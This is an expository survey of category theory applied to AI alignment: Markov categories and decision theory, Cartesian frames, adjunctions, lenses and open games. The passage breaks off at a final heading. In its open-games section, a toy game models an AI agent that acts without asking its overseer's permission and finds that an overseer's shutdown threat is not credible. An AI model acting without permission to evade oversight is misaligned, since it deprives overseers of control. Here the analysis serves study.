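Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Applying it requires conditioning on having taken a particular action, which Markov categories can't express directly. Conditioning deletes the outcomes that conflict with the evidence, so the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1, but in a Markov category the output probabilities of every process must sum to 1 for each input. Di Lavore and Román drop that requirement and add a comparator, a box that passes on a value if its two inputs agree and fails if they don't. They call the result a discrete partial Markov category.

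Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025), in *Partial Markov Categories*, an extended version of that work, illustrate the method with a well-known puzzle. A governor has pardoned one of three prisoners, A, B and C, at random. Prisoner A asks the warden to name someone who will be executed, and the warden, who never names the person asking, says B. Before the answer there are four possible combinations:

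- A has the pardon and the warden says B (probability 1/6).
- A has the pardon and the warden says C (1/6).
- B has the pardon and the warden says C (1/3).
- C has the pardon and the warden says B (1/3).

A comparator that checks for the answer "B" deletes the second and third cases. This leaves 1/6 for A and 1/3 for C, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. Prisoner A's chances are unchanged, but C's have doubled. According to the three authors, such puzzles seem paradoxical because standard notation uses the letter P for every distribution and leaves the underlying model implicit. Drawing the warden's rule as a box requires the modeller to specify it.

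Newcomb's problem works the same way. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing 1 coin. A very accurate predictor has already put 1,000 coins in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Di Lavore and Román start with all four combinations of action and prediction equally likely. One comparator removes the two combinations in which the prediction doesn't match the action. A second keeps only the combination with a particular action. The remaining combination pays 1,000 coins if that action is taking one box, and 1 coin if it is taking both. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box.

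Causal decision theorists disagree, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and taking both always yields one more coin. They would treat the action as an intervention, cutting a box out of the diagram instead of adding a comparator. A full comparison of the two theories in the same notation would be useful, but Di Lavore and Román left it for later. They model a case that is awkward for evidential decision theory, in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. In their model the theory recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the gene. The diagram makes the assumed link between desire and action explicit, but it won't resolve disagreement about the recommendation.

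For finite problems like these, category theory is a convenience. The paper's appendix solves Newcomb's problem with a short Haskell program that lists the combinations and deletes those that don't match. The more substantial result concerns continuous quantities. The chance that a temperature is exactly 20 degrees is zero, so a comparator that checks for it deletes everything and leaves nothing to rescale. Di Lavore and Román show how to add exact observations to any Markov category with conditional probabilities, and how to calculate the results within the original category. This matters to people who design programming languages for statistics, perhaps more than to decision theorists. The extended version, which the Safeguarded AI programme helped to fund, keeps this construction but has no section on decision theory.

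### What a reader gains for the hours

None of these papers estimates how long a newcomer needs to learn to read them, so these figures are guesses. Someone comfortable with Bayesian networks and matrix multiplication could probably learn to read string diagrams, and redo the coin, monitor and smoking calculations, in about ten hours. Following the definitions and theorems in the papers on controllers and causal abstraction might take another 20 to 40 hours, mostly because of functors and natural transformations. The full proofs in the decision theory paper take longer because they rely on monads, which category theory uses to add features such as chance or failure to ordinary functions.

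The low end of this range seems realistic because several of the authors wrote for outsiders. Baltieri and colleagues define everything, starting with "category", and the 2021 paper on Bayesian reasoners has an appendix on diagrams for readers with no category theory. Waseem cites a study in which string diagrams were effective for teaching university-level quantum theory to high school students. That is encouraging, although those students had teachers and were learning a different subject.

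String diagrams give a reader who is already fluent in Bayesian networks a notation in which observing and intervening look different, components have explicit inputs and outputs, and a proof about probabilities sometimes carries over to sets of possibilities with no extra work. Such a reader is unlikely to solve new problems in finite probability with them. The notation is worth ten hours to most people who plan to work on agents or causal abstraction. The further 20 to 40 hours are worthwhile mainly for those who want to contribute to this literature or check its claims. Conditional independence and Pearl's theory of causation should still come first.

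Statisticians are starting to take an interest too. Warwick University's *Compositional Foundations of Statistics & Machine learning Workshop 2026*, a three-day meeting in July, included sessions on Markov categories in random sampling methods, a categorical analysis of conformal prediction (a way to attach guaranteed error rates to a model's predictions), and string diagrams for graphical models. A newcomer could begin with the Python code that comes with the paper by Jacobs and colleagues, and change the data in its smoking example until smoking appears to prevent cancer.

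## Adjunctions and the Cartesian frame model of an agent

A reader can learn string diagrams with almost no other category theory. Adjunctions take more preparation, because their definition uses both functors and naturality. But they appear in many branches of mathematics, and the general theorems about them apply in each. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI built a model of agents, the Cartesian frame, in a category with many adjunctions, so it is a reasonable test of how useful adjunctions are in alignment theory.

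### The definition and two examples

Category theorists write Hom(x, y) for the set of arrows from x to y. Suppose F is a functor from a category C to a category D, and G is a functor from D back to C. F is left adjoint to G, and G is right adjoint to F, if for every object c of C and every object d of D there is a one-to-one matching

Hom(Fc, d) ≅ Hom(c, Gd)

that is natural. Every arrow from F(c) to d then has exactly one partner from c to G(d). Naturality means that extending an arrow and then finding its partner gives the same result as finding the partner and then extending that. For example, if k runs from d to d', the partner of "the arrow, then k" is "the partner, then G(k)".

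The easiest examples come from preorders, here the real numbers and the whole numbers in their usual order (an arrow from x to y means x ≤ y). Let F round a real number x up to its ceiling ⌈x⌉, and let G treat a whole number as a real number. Then for any whole number n,

⌈x⌉ ≤ n exactly when x ≤ n.

The ceiling of 2.3 is 3, so both statements are true when n is 3 or more and false when n is 2 or less. This requires n to be whole, since 2.5 is greater than 2.3 but less than 3. There is never more than one arrow between two numbers, so the matching only requires that both arrows exist or neither does, and naturality is automatic.

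Knowing that something is an adjoint gives a theorist two main things. One is uniqueness, because a functor has at most one left adjoint, up to isomorphism. For example, G alone determines the ceiling of x, which is the smallest whole number n with x ≤ n.

The other is preservation. Left adjoints preserve sums and similar constructions, and right adjoints preserve products and their analogues. In an ordered collection, sums correspond to least upper bounds and products to greatest lower bounds. The ceiling preserves least upper bounds. For example, the numbers 1.9, 1.99, 1.999 and so on have least upper bound 2, whose ceiling is 2, and their ceilings are all 2. But the ceiling need not preserve greatest lower bounds. The numbers 2.1, 2.01, 2.001 and so on have greatest lower bound 2, whose ceiling is 2, but their ceilings are all 3.

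Currying, which programmers often use, is also an adjunction. Suppose a function takes an agent's option from a set A and an environment from a set E, and returns a world in W. It contains the same information as a function that takes only the option and returns a function from environments to worlds. With two options, two environments and four worlds, there are 4⁴ = 256 functions of the first kind. There are 4² = 16 functions from environments to worlds, so with two options there are 16² = 256 functions of the second kind. The left adjoint sends A to the set of pairs A×E, and the right adjoint sends W to the set of functions from E to W.

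Pairing with E therefore preserves sums. If E has four environments, two options and three more options give (2 + 3) × 4 = 8 + 12 = 20 pairs. Taking functions out of E preserves products, because a function that returns a pair is a pair of functions, but it doesn't preserve sums. If E has two elements, there are four functions from E to a two-element set, but only one to each of its one-element subsets, for a total of two.

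### Four coins and a light

*Coarse graining via adjoint functors* (Lynch, 2023) applies an adjunction to an agent that observes the world, following an idea of Adele Dewey Lopez. The world is a row of four coins. The agent's mind is a light that is on when all four coins show the same side and off otherwise.

"Sensation" takes a set U of coin states and returns every light state that U could produce. "Realization" takes a set V of light states and returns every coin state that would produce one of them. For example, the realization of "on" contains two states, all heads and all tails. The sensation of U lies inside V exactly when U lies inside the realization of V. This rule has the same form as the one for ceilings, and it makes sensation left adjoint to realization.

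Now suppose someone turns over the first coin at every step. The coins change deterministically, but a simplified model that tracks only the light is not deterministic, because "on" always changes to "off" while "off" can be followed by either. Turning the coin over twice puts it back, so after two steps the light must be as it was. But an observer who chains two of the model's one-step predictions can conclude only that the light will be on or off, whichever way it started.

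In a reply to Lynch, Matteo Capucci pointed out that the chained prediction always contains the correct one. This is because the adjunction guarantees that sensing a set of coin states and then realizing the result never removes any states, though it may add some that the observer can't tell apart from the originals. A simplified model of this kind can therefore be too vague but never wrong, for any world, agent and rule for change. This useful result takes one line to prove with adjoints, though a patient reader could also prove it with sets.

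### The umbrella and the rain

A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for an agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that maps each option a and environment e to the resulting world a·e in W, the set of possible worlds. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) introduces it as a generalised decision matrix, with a row for each option and a column for each environment. Many frames can share the same W. For example, treating a company, its sales department or one sales rep as the agent gives a different division of the world into agent and environment.

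The framework assumes that the agent is free to choose, so it offers no method for finding agents inside a system such as a neural network. It describes what an agent could do, but not what the agent wants or will do.

Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) use the example of an agent who may carry an umbrella. In the simplest version, the frame has only the first two rows of this table.

| Option | Rain | Sun |
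|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | none, rain | none, sun |
| Umbrella only in rain | umbrella, rain | none, sun |
| Umbrella only in sun | none, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent the set if some row lies entirely outside it. An agent that can do both controls the set. With two rows, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can also ensure that it stays dry by taking the umbrella, since it gets wet only if it rains and it has no umbrella. But it can't prevent staying dry, because going without an umbrella doesn't make it rain, so it doesn't control whether it stays dry.

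A frame has no sensors, so Garrabrant treats observing something as being able to act on it. An agent observes a set S of worlds if, for any two options a and b, it also has an option that gives the same world as a whenever the result is in S, and the same world as b whenever it isn't. The agent with two rows can't observe rain, because neither row is "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none". Adding the last two rows supplies the missing options, so the agent can then observe rain.

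It follows that no agent can observe what it controls, provided there is at least one environment. Suppose the agent could observe whether it has an umbrella, which it also controls. It would then have an option that matches the row without an umbrella whenever the agent has one, and the row with an umbrella whenever it doesn't. This is impossible, because in any environment that option would leave the agent with an umbrella exactly when it left the agent without one.

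Some consequences sound odd. Garrabrant notes in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that an agent with a single option observes everything, because it trivially has every conditional policy. An agent who fully controls the world observes nothing. And if a third environment contains a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, the agent "observes" the meteor and no longer controls even its umbrella, because it can't rule out the world with the meteor. The definitions capture what an agent can condition its choices on, which is only part of what people usually mean by seeing something.

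Real agents also observe things after making some of their choices. In Garrabrant's example, Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. Yosef can't observe Zoe's digit in the full frame, since his first digit can't depend on it. Moving his first digit into the environment leaves a frame for his remaining choice, in which he can observe Zoe's digit. In general, an agent controls less and observes more in its later frames than in its earlier ones.

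### Morphisms and Chu spaces

To compare two agents, Garrabrant defines a morphism from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆). It is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F back to E, such that for every option a in A and every environment f in F,

g(a)⋆f = a·h(f).

One can think of a morphism as an interface that lets the first agent play the second agent's game. The function g translates the first agent's options into moves in that game, and h translates the game's environments into ones the first agent knows. The condition requires each of the first agent's options, paired with a translated environment, to produce the same outcome as the translated option paired with the original environment.

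There is a morphism from the frame with two umbrella options to the frame with four, in which g and h map everything to itself. There is none in the other direction, because "umbrella only in rain" would have to translate to "umbrella" or "no umbrella", and each of those leads to a world that the original option never produces. A morphism shows that the second agent is at least as strong as the first. Anything the first agent can ensure with option a, the second can ensure with g(a), since every world in the row for g(a) also appears in the row for a.

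Garrabrant and colleagues call the equation an adjointness condition, and the rule for ceilings is a special case of it. In one frame, the real numbers are both the options and the environments, and the result is "true" if the option is at most the environment and "false" otherwise. The second frame is the same, but with the whole numbers. If g rounds a real number up and h treats a whole number as a real number, the condition becomes the rule that ⌈x⌉ ≤ n exactly when x ≤ n. But in general the condition equates two worlds, whereas an adjunction matches two sets of arrows, so a reader can understand morphisms of frames without knowing what an adjunction is.

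Frames over W are exactly Chu spaces over W, and by 1979 Michael Barr had systematically studied the kind of category they form. They are also closely related to linear logic, which keeps track of resources. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant explains that much of the early material consists of standard facts about Chu spaces, newly interpreted in terms of agents. Recognizing a known structure thus gave researchers existing operations and theorems to use, which is what advocates of category theory hope will happen.

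### Which results need the category

Readers can follow the definitions of control and observation, and the proof that they exclude each other, using only a matrix. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote their paper for philosophers and put most of the category theory in an appendix. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) redefines the same notions with morphisms, so readers can compare the two approaches.

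The best result of the categorical version concerns observation. The product of two frames describes an agent who must be ready for either of two games while the environment picks which one to play. Take one frame with only the rain column and another with only the sun column, each with the options "umbrella" and "no umbrella". An option in their product is a choice for rain together with a choice for sun, which gives the four rows of the table for an agent who can see the weather. Garrabrant proves that an agent observes S exactly when its frame is the product of a frame whose worlds are all in S and a frame whose worlds are all outside it, ignoring duplicate rows and columns. I doubt many people would notice this from the matrix definition alone, although anyone can check it once they have seen it.

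The new definitions make some proofs very short. For example, the universal property of products almost immediately implies that the combined agent can ensure exactly what both specialists can ensure separately. But proving that the new definition of observation agrees with the old one takes a three-part argument, much longer than the original proof that control and observation exclude each other.

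People are also tempted to skip short proofs. Garrabrant had stated as a trivial fact that an agent who can choose which of two games to play controls exactly what it controls in one game or the other. He deleted the claim after Ramana Kumar found a counterexample with two worlds, x and y. In the first game, one option gives y or x depending on the environment, and the other always gives x, so the agent can guarantee only x. The second game swaps x and y, so the agent can guarantee only y. Controlling x requires being able to guarantee either world, which the agent can't do in either game alone but can do if it chooses between them.

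The definition of a subagent depends more heavily on the category. Garrabrant and colleagues define one frame as a subagent of another by a condition on morphisms. They prove this equivalent to a second condition, similar to currying, in which the larger agent's options are the possible outcomes of a smaller game. They also prove that every such relation splits into two familiar steps, in which the larger agent first commits to a subset of its options and the subagent is then one member of the team that chooses among them. The categorical condition makes it very easy to prove that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what the morphisms represent.

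An adjunction appears when agents form teams. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* defines a "tensor" of two frames, whose agent chooses for both members at once, and an operation called "lollipop", which gives a team with a gap where one member would be. Joining a given agent to a team is left adjoint to leaving a gap for that agent, just as pairing with E is left adjoint to taking functions out of E. Left adjoints preserve sums, so the tensor distributes over sums of frames. Garrabrant instead proves this directly, in a few paragraphs.

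Simplifying the worlds preserves sums and products of frames but not tensors. Suppose Jack, Kate and Luke decide by majority vote whether to have a party. If the worlds record every vote, only two of the 256 candidate environments for the team of Jack and Kate satisfy the tensor's conditions, which is correct because Luke can vote in two ways. If the worlds record only whether the party happens, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's simplified frames includes an environment in which there is no party even if both of them vote for one. This happens because the simplified frames would be the same under a different voting system, in which a coin toss can make one person dictator, and the tensor allows for every system that fits the frames. A theorist who models two AI systems coarsely and then combines the models could make the same mistake.

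Garrabrant did all this while claiming limited familiarity with category theory. In *Category-theory-first approaches*, a comment at the end of the series, Garrabrant suggests that someone more proficient could rewrite the whole framework and greatly improve it. Still, someone without specialist training found a suitable category, learned what the problem required, and published useful definitions, which is fairly good evidence for learning category theory on demand.

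### Finite factored sets and what came after

Garrabrant soon moved from Cartesian frames to finite factored sets. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) judges that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture time, and that factored sets keep many of the frames' benefits. The two frameworks are closely related, since a set of worlds with two factors, such as umbrella and weather, is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't record which factor is the agent.

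The main new idea is the history of a variable, which is the smallest set of factors that determines it. In the earlier example of a penny and a dime, the factors are the two coins' results. The history of the penny's result contains only that result, while the history of whether the coins match contains both. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, so the penny's result comes before whether they match. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories don't overlap, as with the results of the penny and the dime.

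Garrabrant's main theorem, in its simplest form, is that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent for every choice of probabilities in which the factors are independent. The penny and the match aren't orthogonal. If the dime lands heads 90% of the time, the coins match 90% of the time when the penny lands heads and 10% of the time when it lands tails. With a fair dime, both figures are 50%, so the penny and the match are independent. Two fair coins remain awkward for the theory because any two of the three variables (penny, dime and match) are independent. Garrabrant describes this as a major obstacle to using factored sets to reason about logical facts.

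One hope is that the theory can untangle loops of influence. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, opens with a chess game in which a player's guess about the opponent's reply influences the move, which influences the reply. Garrabrant proposes treating the guess as a coarser version of the later position, so that the guess can come before the move and the position can come after it.

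Understanding factored sets takes much less category theory than understanding Cartesian frames. The definitions in Garrabrant's paper use only sets, partitions and products, and the proof of its main theorem relies on polynomials, so readers don't need to know about functors or adjunctions.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) goes further in this direction and restates the theory in terms of random variables. It starts from a weakness of causal graphs. Suppose X lists the energy of every particle in a gas, Y is the average of those energies, and Z is a noisy thermometer reading of Y. Once we know Y, learning X gives us no more information about Z. The same is true if we know X and then learn Y, because X determines Y. Under the rules of d-separation, these two facts would together imply that Z is independent of both X and Y, which is false. So no causal graph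 of the three variables can represent their independences exactly.

In a factored space model, every variable has a history, including averages and other functions of variables. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem for these models that generalizes the classical result about d-separation. Their approach is an alternative to the causal abstractions of Englberger and Dhami, who use a natural transformation to connect a detailed model to a simpler one. In a factored space, the detailed and simple variables belong to the same model, so no transformation between them is needed. Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in applying this to the insides of neural networks, but they leave that to future work.

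Researchers have done less work on frames since the series ended, although Stuart Armstrong related them to a broader category of models at the 2021 summit. Garrabrant's list of open problems included preferences, logical uncertainty and a better account of time. Garrabrant and colleagues also wanted to add probabilities, without which the framework can't express something as basic as "this agent maximises expected utility".

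### How much of this to learn

Lynch's note seems to be the only work on agents and causal models described so far that rests on an adjunction. Cartesian frames contain one, but readers can follow nearly everything about control and observation without it, and the later theory dropped most of the category theory. Readers of alignment papers therefore rarely need to understand adjunctions. They may matter more to someone who invents new frameworks and wants to know in advance which constructions will survive a change of model.

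Learning adjunctions well takes a while. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define them about 200 pages in, and Riehl waits until her fourth chapter. I guess that someone who already understands functors could work through ceilings, currying and the coins in about five hours. Learning to spot an unlabelled adjunction in one's own research probably takes most of a 100-hour course with exercises.

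Frames take less time to learn than adjunctions. A reader who is comfortable with sets could cover the umbrella example and the early posts in a weekend. The later posts are harder, and they introduce so many operations and special frames that a participant in the discussion compiled *Cartesian Frames Definitions* after a reader asked for them all in one place. For most newcomers, I would prioritize conditional independence, then the weekend on frames, then the 100 hours on adjunctions. I would put conditional independence first because factored space models are the more active line of work and depend on it throughout.

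## Lenses in machine learning and game theory

Lenses are much easier to define than adjunctions, because the definition needs only functions. A lens has a forward map, which turns an input into an output, and a backward map, which takes the original input together with feedback on the output and returns feedback on the input. In symbols, a lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) is a pair of maps

f: A → B and f*: A × B′ → A′.

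Suppose another lens, with maps g and g*, runs from (B, B′) to (C, C′). The forward map of the composite sends a to g(f(a)). Its backward map sends a and c′ to

f*(a, g*(f(a), c′)).

The feedback c′ goes back through g* and then through f*. g* also takes g's input, which f produces, so f has to run before g* can.

### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, which computes how to change a neural network's weights, is an example of lens composition. Each backward map multiplies the feedback by the function's slope at its input. The function f(x) = x² has slope 2x, and g(y) = 3y + 1 has slope 3. In the drawing, the forward pass starts from x = 2 and the backward pass starts from feedback of 1. As in earlier string diagrams, ● copies a value.

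```
 x = 2 ──●──[ square ]─ 4 ●──[ 3y + 1 ]── 13
         │                │
 12 ◄──[ × 2x ]◄── 3 ◄──[ × 3 ]◄───────── 1
```

The forward pass gives 4 and then 13. The backward pass turns 1 into 3, and then 3 into 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. This is the slope of 3x² + 1 at x = 2, so a small increase in x raises the output by about 12 times as much.

*Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) restates the chain rule from calculus as the fact that a certain functor preserves composition. This functor sends each differentiable function to a lens made from the function and its derivative. Although the restatement doesn't let anyone compute a new derivative, it is useful because the other parts of a training system are lenses too, including the loss function, the learning rate and the rule for updating weights.

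For example, suppose a model multiplies its input x by a weight p. With p = 3 and x = 2, it predicts 6, but the correct answer is 10. Under the usual squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the feedback on the prediction is 0.4. The backward map of multiplication returns two suggested changes, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the weight and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for the input. Ordinary training applies the change to the weight and discards the one for the input, which raises the prediction to 3.8 × 2 = 7.6. Deep dreaming, which alters an image until a trained network classifies it as, say, a cat, keeps the weight fixed and changes the input. In this example, that raises the prediction to 3 × 3.2 = 9.6. In the diagram, the two techniques differ only in which wire has the update box.

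The lens description also covers systems without ordinary slopes. In a Boolean circuit every value is 0 or 1, so an engineer can't nudge a weight by 0.8. Cruttwell and colleagues replace addition with "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Suppose the circuit computes "p and x", where the parameter p is 0, the input x is 1, and the correct answer is 1. The circuit outputs 0, so the error is 1. The backward map multiplies the error by x and returns 1 for p, which means p should be flipped. With p = 1, the circuit gives the correct answer.

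Cruttwell and colleagues wrote a Python library on this plan, and a model built with it recognised handwritten digits about as accurately as an equivalent model in Keras, a standard package. This shows that the formulation is correct and that people can program with it, but not that it trains networks any better. A later thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), uses the same language to distinguish two ways of running backpropagation. A program can store every intermediate value on the forward pass, or save memory by recomputing values when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing corresponds to composing lenses, and storing corresponds to composing optics, a generalisation of lenses that can carry extra information from the forward pass to the backward pass.

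In programming, the word "lens" usually implies extra laws. A programmer's lens reads and replaces one part of a data structure, such as the email address in a contact record. Reading the address after replacing it should return the new address, and replacing it with the address already there should change nothing. Many definitions add that a second replacement should completely override the first. Training lenses don't obey these laws. For the squaring lens at x = 2, "replacing" the output with 1 returns 4, and squaring 4 gives 16, not 1. The laws generally don't make sense for training, because the forward map carries values and the backward map carries changes in values.

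### Open games

In game theory, the feedback is a payoff. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, define an open game, which is a piece of a game that modellers can connect to other pieces. It has four parts:

- a set of strategies;
- a play map, which takes a strategy and an observation and returns a move;
- a backward payoff map, which takes a strategy, an observation and a payoff, and returns a payoff for whoever moved earlier;
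- a best-response condition, which determines the best strategies given what has happened so far and how later payoffs will depend on the move.

Each strategy gives a lens made from the play map and the payoff map. The best-response condition must cover every possible rule for later payoffs, because the modeller doesn't yet know what the piece will connect to.

Suppose an AI agent can ask permission before acting or act without asking. Its overseer sees which it did, then leaves the agent running or shuts it down. The table lists the agent's payoff first, then the overseer's.

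| | Leave running | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Ask permission | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Act without asking | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agent's piece has two strategies, "ask" and "act". A strategy for the overseer's piece specifies a response to each, and the payoff map of the overseer's piece returns the agent's payoff. If the overseer's strategy is to shut the agent down only when it acts without asking, the payoff map returns 1 for "ask" and 0 for "act", so the agent's best response is to ask. Once the agent has asked, the overseer gets 2 from leaving it running and 0 from shutting it down, so the overseer's strategy is also a best response. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

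If the overseer instead leaves the agent running regardless of what it does, the payoff map returns 1 for "ask" and 2 for "act". The agent then acts without asking, and the overseer prefers 1 to 0, so this is also an equilibrium.

### What composition guarantees about equilibria

Anyone who knows the best responses of each piece of a game in every context can calculate those of the whole game. Ghani and colleagues show that composing single decisions in this way recovers the usual pure-strategy Nash equilibria, both for games where everyone moves at once and for games where players take turns and see all earlier moves. As with recording capabilities in the example of the leaked files, this works because each piece comes with more information than a single verdict.

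The equilibria of a game's parts, taken separately, don't determine the equilibria of the whole game, which may have none. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each player has a best reply to any choice by the other, but whatever they choose, the loser will want to switch.

An equilibrium may also be bad for every player. In Ghani and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so both defect, although a single decision-maker controlling both would cooperate.

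The overseer example shows another limit. The overseer loses a point by shutting down an agent that has already acted, so its threat to do so isn't credible. The outcome in which the agent asks permission is still an equilibrium, because the composition rule requires the overseer's strategy to be best only after the move the agent actually makes. Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means each player's strategy must also be best after moves that never happen. Ghani and colleagues note that their definition is weaker than subgame perfection.

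Their original theory also left out random strategies. According to *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023), later researchers extended it to more general settings, including Bayesian games, where players lack some information. *Game Petri Nets* (2026) models how the outcome of one game makes other games possible, and treats open games as a complementary way to describe how information flows inside a game.

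*A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) deals with payoffs that are only approximately known. A strategy counts as approximately best if it would be exactly best under payoffs that differ from the stated ones by at most ε. In the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.5, adding half a point to cooperating and taking half a point from defecting makes them equal, so mutual cooperation is an approximate equilibrium.

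Ghani proves that in simultaneous games with finitely many moves, one can find all the approximate equilibria by approximating each player's decision separately and then composing the results. In sequential games, if the backward maps never magnify differences in payoffs, this method still finds every approximate equilibrium but may also return combinations of strategies that aren't one. Under that condition, if the method returns no dangerous combination, the game has no dangerous approximate equilibrium. This would help anyone who has to check a system of agents one part at a time, though they would still need to know the agents' payoffs fairly well.

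### Categorical cybernetics and invariant preferences

Backpropagation and open games both use lenses with an adjustable part, which is the weights in backpropagation and the strategy in open games. David Dalrymple, who now directs Safeguarded AI, presented a common generalisation of the two in 2019, and *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024) cites it. Also in 2019, Jules Hedges proposed a field around such processes and called it categorical cybernetics. In the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022), Hedges defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems.

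The field has since expanded to include reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Suppose an agent's policy takes it from state s to state t and earns a reward of 1, and the agent currently values t at 5. If it discounts future rewards by 10% per step, it should value s at 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. In the corresponding lens, the forward map sends s to t, and the backward map turns the value 5 into 5.5. In *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) build on this step to describe four major families of algorithms as extreme cases of one construction. They take this as strong evidence that the approach is natural. Their construction is a new formulation of known algorithms and doesn't improve on them.

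Hedges's most direct proposal about safety is in CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, a blog post from early 2024. Some network designs guarantee a property whatever the network learns. For instance, a network that applies the same function to every item in a list and adds up the results gives the same answer whatever the items' order and whatever its weights. Categorical deep learning aims to extend such guarantees to many more kinds of structure. Hedges wanted to go further and design networks that provably act on preferences the designer chose, no matter what they learn. Other safety methods, such as supervising the deployed system, would then be additional safeguards.

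The main difficulty, as Hedges acknowledges, is that an agent acts on its model of the world. A robot with a guaranteed aversion to flooding a building can still flood it if its model of the pipes is wrong. Hedges also worried that such an agent might systematically deceive itself. The post pitched an unfunded project and contains no theorem or design. Hedges proposed to start by studying how preferences relate to loss, the quantity that training minimises.

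The institute's later work was mostly on other things. CyberCat Institute (2025) reports that its software for open games became a profitable company, 20squares, and that a pricing engine had an international airline as a client. It lists machine learning and mechanism design among the technologies still in development, but not invariant preferences. The summaries of later posts on the institute's blog don't mention the idea either, so the safety proposal seems to have stalled.

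### Categorical active inference

Active inference is a theory in which an agent's preferences are part of its predictions. For example, an agent that "prefers" a room at 20 degrees expects to observe 20 degrees and acts to bring that about. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) explains that researchers in this tradition usually use such expectations instead of reward functions. The theory is contested, and *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) cites several critiques. Expressing active inference in categorical terms would not answer objections to the theory itself.

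The categorical work began with a theorem. Smithe (2021), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, proves that Bayesian inversions compose like lenses. In the earlier example of a monitor with a faulty log, suppose the log records the wrong verdict 10% of the time. Running the monitor forward gives its overall alarm rate, 5.85%, which an investigator needs to calculate that a logged alarm has about a 36% chance of being real. An attack is present in about 15% of cases when the monitor raises an alarm and about 0.1% when it stays silent, so the chance of an attack given a logged alarm is about 5.6%. The forward maps carry the prior along, and the backward maps use it to update on the evidence.

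*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) is more ambitious and much less finished. It describes agents that manage other agents, and agents whose available actions and observations can change, as when a person closes their eyes and receives different inputs. Developers could write an agent's goals as formal conditions and check its policies against them, much as a compiler checks a program. A managing agent could pass these conditions to the agents that carry them out. Smithe calls the paper an announcement of work in progress, and its appendices sketch the structures without proving that any agent is safe. In March 2026 it was still a starting point for discussion. In *Categorical systems theory*, Corfield (2026) planned an informal session at the Topos Institute on this approach to control and on cases where the behaviour of a whole differs from the combined behaviour of its parts.

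The good regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues is the strongest result about agents in this area. It came partly from an effort to understand the free energy principle, the idea behind active inference. Their agent is in effect a lens. The forward map gives the action for each internal state, and the backward map takes an internal state and a sensor reading and returns a new state. But the theorem doesn't depend on lenses, and Virgo and colleagues don't know whether it has a precise connection to the free energy principle.

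### Whether lenses repay the effort

Someone who knows calculus and some game theory could probably learn the definition of a lens and redo the calculations above in an afternoon. This is worth doing because lenses appear throughout categorical work on agents, and *Polynomial Functors* builds on a more flexible version of them. Reading the papers on open games or reinforcement learning properly would take much longer, perhaps 20 to 40 hours, because they also rely on monoidal categories and optics.

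Most newcomers would do better to spend those further hours on ordinary game theory or reinforcement learning. The overseer example is easier to solve with a table, and ruling out the empty threat requires subgame perfection, which lenses don't supply. The longer study makes sense for someone who wants to build software for modelling many interacting agents, or to extend Ghani's theorem on approximate equilibria. Newcomers can test their interest by adding a third player to the overseer example, perhaps a regulator who moves first, and seeing whether the composition rule makes the work easier.

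## Whether category theory has proved anything about AI that other tools could not

Open games can be convenient without being necessary, but the professor Pierre R consulted about a thesis wanted results about AI that would be impossible, or much harder, to prove without category theory.

### Three grades of use

A patient mathematician can usually unpack a categorical proof into statements about sets and functions, so requiring that a result be impossible to prove with other tools is too strict a test. Grading what category theory contributes is more useful.

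The lowest grade is renaming, which means restating something familiar in categorical language. *To Describe or Construct Statistical Learning Models Using the Category-theoretical Language* (2026) is an extreme case. It treats a category as a family of objects without arrows, even though it concedes that arrows are "the real thrust of category theory".

The middle grade is organising, where one framework covers several results that people had treated separately. Lorenz and Tull did this when they recognized several definitions of causal abstraction as natural transformations. Such a framework can save work, but *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) calls generality the main limitation of category theory, because theorists still have to add their own accounts of similarity, uncertainty and learning.

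The strongest contribution category theory can make is to prove something about AI that was previously out of reach. Ideally, the result should interest people who know no category theory, because otherwise it may only answer a question that arose from the framework itself.

### What category theorists answered

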